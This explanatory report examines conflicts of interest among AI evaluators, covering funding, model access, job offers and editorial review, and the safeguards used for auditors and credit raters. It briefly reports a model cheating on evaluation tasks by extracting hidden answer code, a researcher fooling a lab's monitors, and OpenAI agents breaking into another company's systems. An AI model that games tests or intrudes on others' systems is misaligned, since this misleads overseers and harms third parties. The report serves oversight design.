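# Independence of AI evaluators and benchmark maintainers when their results decide deployment or payment

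## What AI evaluators do and what depends on their results

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, or the practices of the company that builds it, and reports a judgement. The judgement may be a score on a set of programming tasks or a verdict on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. These results used to matter mainly to researchers, but companies now use them to decide whether to release a model, a few laws have begun to require evaluations, and some contracts pay out according to a published score. Meanwhile, many evaluators depend on the companies they test for money, access to the models, later jobs or permission to publish. How far should anyone believe these evaluators, and which safeguards would make their results easier to believe?

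### Who tests AI models

Developers, the companies that build the models, do most of the testing themselves. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), they have material that outsiders rarely see, such as user data and the results of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They also have a stake in the results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this conflict of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should write the tests, along with the skill and inside information needed to write a good one.

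There are few outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, and describes participation as voluntary and limited to a handful of developers. METR is a nonprofit that studies how much work AI models can do without human help. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, a security company, and more recently the consulting firm Accenture.

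Governments also test models, chiefly through Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both are publicly funded, but they have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An institute can also take part in a joint test without controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified the roles of all ten national and regional institutes in three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but the records show no case in which it ran a model itself.

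Benchmark maintainers, by contrast, run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. They write the tasks, score the models and revise the set when it stops being useful for comparing them. Some keep part of the questions secret (a held-out set) so that models cannot score well by having seen the answers in training. Maintainers may influence funding even if they have no part in release decisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists benchmark scores among the things investors, agencies and foundations look at when they allocate capital.

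### One model, from internal test to system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, with a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. The company's policy sets capability levels and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach higher ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its own teams placed the model's chemical and biological risk at the level for help with known weapons, below the level for novel ones. They had considered several weaknesses in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, disqualifying for the higher level, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on them. Anthropic then chose the same expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5. On AI research, its teams judged the model far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers.

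Anthropic's summary of its risk findings cited an outside test only on this last point. METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation (2026) describes ten business days of access through the API (the interface by which other software queries the model) and five testing tasks. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic wrote in the card that the findings from external testing were consistent with its own determination. That is accurate but weaker than it may sound, because METR had stated that its work was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that METR and another firm, Frontier Design, had tested the model before release.

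METR could have affected the release by concluding that the model was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic would then have had to revise its own finding, answer METR in public or hold the model back, but the choice would have been Anthropic's. OpenAI has similar discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its framework, in which OpenAI promises outside evaluation if it deems deeper testing warranted, and then "when available and feasible". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that when Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks in November 2026, the reason it gave was its own finding that its misuse filters were not yet good enough.

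Outside reviewers sometimes get companies to revise their documents. METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report in the ways the update anticipated. It is hard for outsiders to see how often findings lead to more than such revisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* traced public responses to outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without publicly saying so, so 86% is an upper limit on the share of findings they neglected.

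More is coming to depend on evaluators' results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now includes third-party evaluation, and an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A favourable result is worth more to a developer when it satisfies a law than when it only helps promote a launch.

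### One contract, from score to payment

Prediction markets such as Polymarket have sold contracts on which company's model will top a public leaderboard on a given date. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 "yes" shares on company A at 40 cents each, for $400. The contract names the leaderboard as its settlement source, which means the published scores decide who gets paid. On that date, the leaderboard shows A's best model at 1,500 points and B's at 1,497, so the market pays $1 a share and the trader receives $1,000. If the maintainer had removed a batch of suspect votes that morning and A had lost four points, the shares would have paid nothing. The maintainer doesn't have to be a party to the contract, or even know it exists.

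### Who performs and funds the evaluations

The best count of who does this work comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and those organisations to their funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and roughly 166 were external. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Funding is concentrated in a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, more than it would be if allocated by chance.

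The method covers only what people disclose, so it misses undeclared donors and any test that a developer commissioned but left out of its system card. A plain count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a long investigation. The map records ties but does not show whether any of them biased a result. The internal share does not measure quality, which varies by subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers 186 developers' release reports and 248 outside sources, finds that the developers' own reporting on matters such as bias and environmental impact is sparse and often superficial.

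A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another, whether or not it changes the result. Bias is a systematic difference between the result an evaluator reports and the one a disinterested evaluator would have reported. An evaluator is independent in fact if such ties do not affect its work, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would worry a reasonable outsider. Outsiders may also worry about ties other than money from developers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

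Bias is hard to spot because even disinterested evaluators have to make choices that affect the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer could have published only one and defended the choice, picking a low figure if the question was danger or a high one if the developer was selling the product.

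### How evaluators come to depend on developers

The most obvious financial tie between an evaluator and a developer is a fee. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Economists call an arrangement in which the tested company pays for the test "issuer-pays". Donations can create a similar tie. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit has carried out no paid evaluations and took no revenue from developers as organisations in 2025. But 6% of its revenue that year came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, as unrestricted donations out of their own holdings.

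Evaluators depend on developers for access to models, even when they take no payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Publicly funded evaluators also depend on this access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The American government had asked developers not to share them before release, and reportedly withdrew that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An evaluator that relies on such access may avoid findings that could lose it access to the next model, even if no one has made a threat.

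Jobs at AI developers can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the field, points to the head of the evaluation group Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Past employment doesn't prove that later evaluations are biased, and some evaluators learned their trade at a developer. Future employment is a stronger concern. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is offered four times his salary, plus shares, by the company he is testing. Bak-Coleman argues that the employment check in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation from a forum of twelve research organisations, misses pending offers of this kind.

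An evaluator that invests in AI companies or sells them other services has a financial stake in the whole industry. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains benchmarks, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. It also sells work to industry partners, aims to charge them at least as much as consultants do, and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements. Transluce bars itself from owning shares in developers and removes staff from evaluations of a company's systems if they have a significant financial interest in that company.

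A developer can control what an evaluator publishes after the evaluator has reached its conclusions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood the review to be about trade secrets, and it did not change its conclusions. It also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

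The last tie is early knowledge of results. METR (2026) dates the observations in its Claude Mythos 5.2 summary to September 23, 47 days before the summary appeared on November 9. Nobody has suggested that anyone misused the interval, but people who know a result before the public does could trade on it, and a company that grants early access can withhold it next time.

### When shading a result pays

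A simple condition ties these channels together. Let B be the value of the future favour an evaluator can win by shading a result, p the chance that someone catches the shading, and L the loss to the evaluator if that happens. For someone who cares only about the expected payoff, shading pays when

B > p × L.

If Bak-Coleman's imaginary evaluator earns $150,000, a job offer at four times that salary would add $450,000 in the first year, before any shares. If a glowing report raises his chance of getting the offer by about 67 percentage points, say from 20% to 87%, then his expected gain from shading the report, B, is about $300,000. If the chance of exposure, p, is 5% and the resulting loss in earnings and damages, L, is $4 million, his expected loss is $200,000. Shading would therefore leave him about $100,000 ahead. At a 7.5% chance of exposure, the expected loss would equal the gain.

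Changing any one of the three terms can reverse the result. A cooling-off period, a required gap before an evaluator may join a company he has tested, might cut B to $100,000 because most such offers would lapse in the meantime. If backchecks, in which someone else repeats a measurement to find out whether the first was truthful, raised p to 10%, the expected loss would be $400,000. Doubling L to $8 million instead would have the same effect.

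| Safeguard | Term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on developers' fees and gifts, or a third party that assigns evaluators | B falls | The developer has less to give |
| Cooling-off period | B falls | The job comes later, or never |
| Ban on shares and side business | B falls | A good verdict earns nothing elsewhere |
| Rotation (a new evaluator after a fixed time) | B falls, p rises | There is less business to protect, and a successor rereads the work |
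| Backchecks, inspections, several evaluators | p rises | Someone else can find the difference |
| Disclosure of ties and methods | p rises | Readers know where to look |
| Liability, loss of licence | L rises | Exposure costs more |

A redaction right, which lets a developer remove material from a report before publication, can make a distorted result harder to detect by hiding the evidence a checker would need. The chance of detection also depends on the size of the distortion. An outright lie about a test is fairly easy to expose, but a choice between two defensible scoring rules may leave nothing to catch, so the chance of detecting a small distortion can be close to zero even when inspectors are good.

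The condition describes a person who calculates, so it may not hold for unconscious bias. An evaluator who has come to like the people she tests may sincerely read a doubtful result in their favor, and a heavier penalty will not deter her, because she does not think she is shading anything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks start to become friends with the people they audit. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cutting the tie might still help. A backcheck could also find the error, whatever caused it, but only if the second evaluator does not share the first one's sympathies.

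### Three older fields with the same problem

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA downwards, and investors use the grades to decide what to buy. The borrower, or the bank that packages the debt, usually pays for the grade. Before 2008 the agencies gave top grades to huge volumes of securities backed by American home loans. The US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Congress responded in 2010 with measures that included yearly inspections of the agencies.

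Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business, and the company pays them. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other services to Enron. Tech Policy Press draws the lesson for AI that "financial dependence undermines oversight", though the Enron case alone cannot show whether the audit fee or the fees for other services undermined the audit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but the act created a body to inspect auditors, barred them from providing many other services to the companies they audit, and required lead audit partners to rotate.

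Statistical offices measure inflation, unemployment and public debt, and are paid by the government whose record those figures describe. That government often has an election to win. In October 2009 a new Greek government estimated that year's budget deficit at about 12.5% of national income, up from the 3.7% its predecessor had forecast that spring. Later revisions raised the estimate above 15%. In a report, the European Commission blamed poor methods and political pressure. In 2010 Greece moved its statistical office out of the finance ministry and made it an independent authority answerable to parliament. The European Union also gave its own statistical office, Eurostat, wider powers to inspect member states' accounts.

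## The case for keeping developers' money away from evaluators

Anthropic chose and is paying the firm that will place evaluators inside the company, just as borrowers choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Opponents of such arrangements object to both the choosing and the paying, because a developer can stop paying an evaluator or pick a more agreeable one next time.

The opponents' best example comes from credit rating. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer groups, argued in *Support the Franken Amendment to Eliminate the Conflict of Interest* (2010) that the rating agencies had glossed over the risks of mortgage bonds to win business from the issuers who picked and paid them. In the Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, read his colleagues an email from the rating agency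 Moody's to the bank Merrill Lynch. Moody's wrote that without agreement on its fee "it will be difficult for us to continue with this process". In the same email, it accepted terms on the assumption that Merrill would help find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings".

Removing the fee lowers B, the value of the favour, so unlike inspections and penalties, it can deter shading too subtle for anyone to catch. It may also reduce unconscious bias.

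### Donations

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It takes none from AI companies and cannot accept gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its donors, who support the organisation as a whole, include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. The rest of its income comes from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR negotiates access with developers, and its reports disclose any conflicts it could not remove.

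METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access as another example.

Developers still give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Evaluators have to run a model to test it, so free access for that purpose is hard to avoid, but free tokens for other research are closer to a gift. If a developer withdrew them after a harsh report, METR would have to buy computing out of its own budget or do less research.

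METR has gained access to AI companies without taking fees from them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), donations helped pay for a risk assessment that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its existing monitors "with modest effort". METR had no fee to lose by reporting this, though a paid consultant might have reported it too.

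### A common fund

Developers could also pay for evaluations through a common fund instead of paying their own evaluators. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to such a fund. They cited spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compared this with what large American listed companies pay their auditors.

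An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set the conditions for qualifying as an evaluator. The fund would select an evaluator for each assessment, pay it, and replace it after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested building on the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the industry and gives research grants. One of the fund's announcements, copied on the Longterm Wiki, lists projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, including a SecureBio project on whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Paying researchers for projects they have proposed is quite different from sending an evaluator to test a particular model before its release.

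### Assignment by a neutral board

Developers could also pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The best-developed plan for this came from credit rating, where issuers would have kept paying for ratings but no longer chosen the agency. James Lardner of the think tank Demos called for a clearinghouse of this kind in December 2009, according to Demos' *Senate Votes to Clean Up Credit Ratings Market*. Franken turned the idea into an amendment to the Senate's financial reform bill in May 2010.

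Roger Wicker of Mississippi became the amendment's first Republican cosponsor after hearing Franken's speech. He rose to say that he had not intended to speak that night but agreed with much of what Franken had said, and he then signed on. Senate veterans told MinnPost (2010) that they had not seen that kind of conversion in more than ten years. The amendment passed 64 to 35 on May 13, 2010, according to Wicker's *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate* (2010). Eleven Republicans voted for it, by the count in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*.

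The plan covered structured finance products, meaning securities built out of pools of loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out the procedure in the Federal Register (2011):

1. The SEC creates a board with an odd number of members. Investors hold a majority, and issuers, rating agencies and independents get at least one seat each.
2. Agencies apply to the board to qualify for particular kinds of product.
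3. An issuer that wants a first rating has to ask the board. It may not approach an agency itself.
4. The board picks a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation. It may give more work to agencies with better records, but may not consider which agency the issuer prefers.
5. The agency can refuse if it explains why in writing, and the board then picks another. Agencies set their own fees unless the board decides that fees need rules.
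6. The board evaluates every agency at least once a year, looking at how the rated products performed and how accurate its rivals were.

Issuers could still buy second and third ratings from anyone they liked. Franken expected these to be more honest too, because investors could compare them with the first.

According to ThinkAdvisor (2010), Standard & Poor's objected that agencies would have less reason to compete or improve their methods, that their opinions would grow more alike, and that investors might think the government endorsed an assigned rating. The company had a lot to lose, since the SEC estimated that the three largest agencies had produced about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings. But the last objection is serious, and it would also apply to an AI evaluator assigned by an official body.

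Christopher Dodd, who was steering the bill through the Senate, thought the proposal had merit but needed more study, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, gave the SEC two years to study the idea and report on it. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system, using the Senate's version unless it found a better one, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate".

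The SEC's meeting log, *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study*, shows that officials heard from both sides, meeting Fitch, Moody's, Franken and a smaller agency, Kroll, between January 26 and February 10, 2012. The report came out on December 18, about five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, it covered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that lets agencies the issuer has not hired see the same data as the hired agency, and other ways of paying agencies. The report recommended a roundtable, which took place on May 14, 2013, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

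No board was created, and the industry continued to oppose one. The Structured Finance Association (2021) warned that assignment would "simply replace one potential conflict for another" and let a small board's judgement override that of many investors. Because nobody tried the plan, we don't know whether it would have made ratings more accurate. Evidence on whether changing who pays changes the result has to come from elsewhere, including experiments with pollution inspectors.

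### Five developers and a lottery

Suppose five AI developers each spend between $20 billion and $100 billion a year on general-purpose AI, for a total of $300 billion. A levy of 0.05% on that spending raises $150 million a year for a fund, which pays a fixed fee of $5 million for each of 30 evaluations. The fund chooses the evaluator for each one by lot from five qualified groups, so each group gets an average of six jobs a year, worth $30 million in total.

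Suppose instead that developers hired evaluators directly, and that a developer would rehire a friendly evaluator 90% of the time and a harsh one 40% of the time. With a $5 million fee, the 50-point difference would make shading a report worth $2.5 million in expected fees. Under the lottery, a group has a 20% chance of drawing that developer's next job whatever it wrote about the last model, so this part of B falls to zero. The developer also can't shop for a lenient group or offer a higher fee.

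A developer can still offer the lead evaluator a job, hire the group as consultants, or give it better access than other groups get. If the levy is voluntary, the largest developer can also threaten to leave. Its exit would shrink the fund to $100 million and 20 jobs, and each group would lose an average of $10 million a year. If a harsh report raised the chance of that exit by more than 25 percentage points, the group that wrote it would have more to lose than under direct hiring. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but evaluators would still have a stake in the growth of the whole industry. If an alarming finding led all five developers to cut their spending by 10%, the fund would lose $15 million.

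A fixed fee also gives evaluators a reason to skimp, since a group that spends $3 million on a $5 million job keeps the difference. Franken proposed to counter this by sending more work to the rating agencies with the best records. That would be hard for AI. The SEC had already asked how to measure accuracy for products that almost never default, and catastrophes caused by AI models raise the same problem. An evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model may never be proved wrong, so a fund would probably have to pay for backchecks to find out who does careful work.

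### Donors with stakes in developers

The main objection to donations is that donors may own part of the companies under test. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving". He also holds METR to its own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

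*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay critical of the field's funding, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that grades developers' safety practices. Anthropic's announcement of the round confirms the amount and Tallinn's role, and lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the other investors. The $124 million is the total from all the investors, so it does not show the size of Tallinn's stake, then or now. Two of the investors also have ties to METR's funding. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on whose recommendation METR receives money.

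Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The essay puts its grants for AI safety research since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. These figures are uncertain because the essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, while TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the total since 2014 at about $7 billion.

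Individual grants are easier to trace. Coefficient's records list $36,566,000 for Redwood Research, which helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. These sums show how far the two groups depend on one funder, but not what that funder's donors own. Neither Bak-Coleman nor the essay gives the size of anyone's current holding in Anthropic.

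In an interview reported by TNW, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, answered the general charge by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that philanthropy can pay for guardrails sooner than governments can, and that nobody should want the labs to regulate themselves. METR replies in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors protects its work, and its published list does not name Coefficient. Bak-Coleman anticipated the defense that some investors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answered that the structure and the public's perception of it matter more than anyone's intentions. The transfers do remove the donor's personal gain when the shares rise, but the charity that holds them then has more to give.

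A donor's stake still seems a weaker conflict than a fee. The donor does not usually pick who tests a given model, and an evaluator with many donors can survive losing one. Some donors also give because they fear AI catastrophes, which could tilt results towards alarm and against their own investments. According to the essay, SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times, a record that fits a bias in either direction. A dominant funder, however, can decide which evaluators exist, and groups whose approach it dislikes may never produce a report for anyone to check.

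The stakes could soon grow, because all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the groups that oversee it. METR bans such employees from giving to it directly, but it is less clear whether the ban applies when an employee gives to a pooled fund and someone else at the fund chooses METR.

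### Whether donations are enough

Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient", but "insufficient" looks out of date for METR. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is more than the largest annual contribution Koivula and Tlaie expected from any single developer, although the commitments may cover several years of work. METR needs large sums partly because, as Barnes explained, it has to pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs.

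Redwood's finances show how unpredictable the money can be. By the essay's reading of its tax filings, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it spent $2.9 million in 2024. The $36.6 million grant came in November 2025. Redwood survived on its savings, but a group without any would have had to lay off its researchers.

TNW points to a risk all these groups share. If donations come increasingly from fortunes made in AI, a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when the companies were under most pressure to cut corners. A levy on developers' capital spending would shrink in the same slump, unless the fund had saved during good years.

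## The case for paid evaluators who are licensed and inspected

Some people would let developers keep paying evaluators, as companies pay their auditors, provided that evaluators become a regulated profession. Annual audits required by law would give evaluators an income that doesn't depend on how well donors' shares are doing. These people accept that a fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the client, so they want evaluators to stand to lose more by slanting a report than by losing the client. A firm that needs a licence to work and expects inspectors to review its files risks all its business if it slants a report for one client.

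A legal duty to be audited would also reduce the developer's power over evaluators. Today, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop inviting evaluators in. If audits were compulsory, it could change firms but would still have to hire one.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company's board hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts no longer choose the firm that checks them. Committee members may take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. An AI developer could copy this by having independent directors choose the evaluator instead of the team that wants to launch the model.

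Section 201 bars a firm from selling eight kinds of service to a company while auditing it: bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management or personnel functions, investment services, and legal or expert work unrelated to the audit. Regulators can add to the list. The firm may sell other services, such as tax advice, only if the company's audit committee approves them beforehand. Without these limits, an auditor might check systems it had designed, or audit less strictly to protect a bigger contract for other services.

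Section 203 requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step aside after five years in a row, but the firm can stay for decades. Under the cooling-off rule in Section 206, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. An auditor can take one of these jobs without waiting, but the firm then loses the client.

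The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. A firm must register with the board before auditing a listed company. The board's inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select particular audits and review the working papers. The board can fine a firm, bar an individual or cancel a registration. It publishes its inspection reports, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months.

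### Tighter limits in Europe

The European Union went further in 2014, with rules for listed companies, banks and insurers that took effect in June 2016. The whole audit firm must leave after ten years and stay away for four. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

The rules also cap an auditor's fees from a client for other permitted services at 70% of its average audit fee from that client over the previous three years. If Andersen's $25 million audit fee from Enron had been its average, the cap would have limited its fees for other work to $17.5 million, instead of the $27 million it earned. If one client supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for three years running, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. If the share stays that high, the firm can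 keep the audit for at most two more years.

Whether any of this made audits more accurate is a question for the research on auditing, but it gave AI reformers a template.

### Four levels of assurance

The fullest adaptation to AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that an audit should cover a whole company, because a developer with a well-behaved flagship model may be running a riskier one internally. The paper grades audits by how much error or deception the auditor could catch, in four AI Assurance Levels:

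| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | Auditors and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | One group, which discloses its conflicts |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Accredited firms with several clients, cooling-off periods and disclosed terms |
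| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited firms, with money from someone other than the developer |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Adds hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Accredited firms, probably with government involvement |

A level 1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It might discover that a model can write working attack code, but not that the company had concealed a second model. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and could catch it reporting only favourable results. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment, and a level 4 audit should be reliable even when a company or country is determined to cheat. METR's ten business days of API access to Opus 5.5 would rank near the bottom of level 1.

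The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, but said heavy investment might make both ready during 2027.

The proposed independence rules borrow from accounting but are looser where experts are scarce. A lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the company under audit, while others on the team would only have to disclose theirs. Cooling-off periods would apply to moves between auditor and developer in either direction, but a recent employee of the developer could still work on an audit as a specialist subcontractor. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

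The paper follows the accounting model less closely on payment than on other matters. It says that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for repeat business, and it calls for progress towards other arrangements by the end of 2026. It lists insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and business customers as possible sources of payment, without choosing among them. Its plan, the most detailed for professional AI auditing, accepts fees from developers at the lower levels but not at level 3, where the stakes are higher.

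### How much one client may pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* also says audit firms should avoid "material" dependence on one client, which means earning so much from that client that the firm's independence could reasonably appear threatened. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper sets no figure for AI because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay below either limit.

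The figure matters because it determines how good the inspectors have to be. Suppose a firm gets a share s of its revenue from one developer and will lose that client if it reports honestly. If it shades the report instead, it faces a probability p of losing its licence, and with it all its revenue. In the terms used earlier, B is s times the firm's revenue and L is the whole of it, so shading pays when

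s > p.

If a client provides 10% of a firm's revenue, a chance above one in ten of losing the licence is enough to deter the firm from shading its results. For a firm with four equal clients, the chance must exceed one in four. A firm with a single client has nothing to lose by shading, however good the inspectors are. If an honest report would drive the client away only half the time, the required chance halves.

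The paper suggests that a firm could lower the share by auditing other AI companies or doing work other than audits. Non-audit work may create new conflicts if it involves selling AI products or advice.

### Illinois requires an audit but no licence

Illinois's SB 315 will make AI developers hire an outside assessor. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The California and New York laws only make developers describe how they use outside assessors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

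The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements. These include following a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

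Under the independence provisions, a developer may not hire an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on what the audit finds. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

The act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count and an audit fee cannot, since the law allows it, but it is uncertain whether a consulting contract does. A developer might pay a firm $2 million for the audit and $20 million for advice without breaking any explicit rule, whereas the European cap would limit the advisory fees to $1.4 million. The act also does not require auditors to rotate, observe a cooling-off period or hold a licence, and it provides for no inspectors. Its fines,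 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on the developer. An auditor that slants a report has no licence to lose, though it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

The developer also publishes the report, after removing trade secrets and material that could endanger security. It must describe and justify what it removes, but the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy.

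### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

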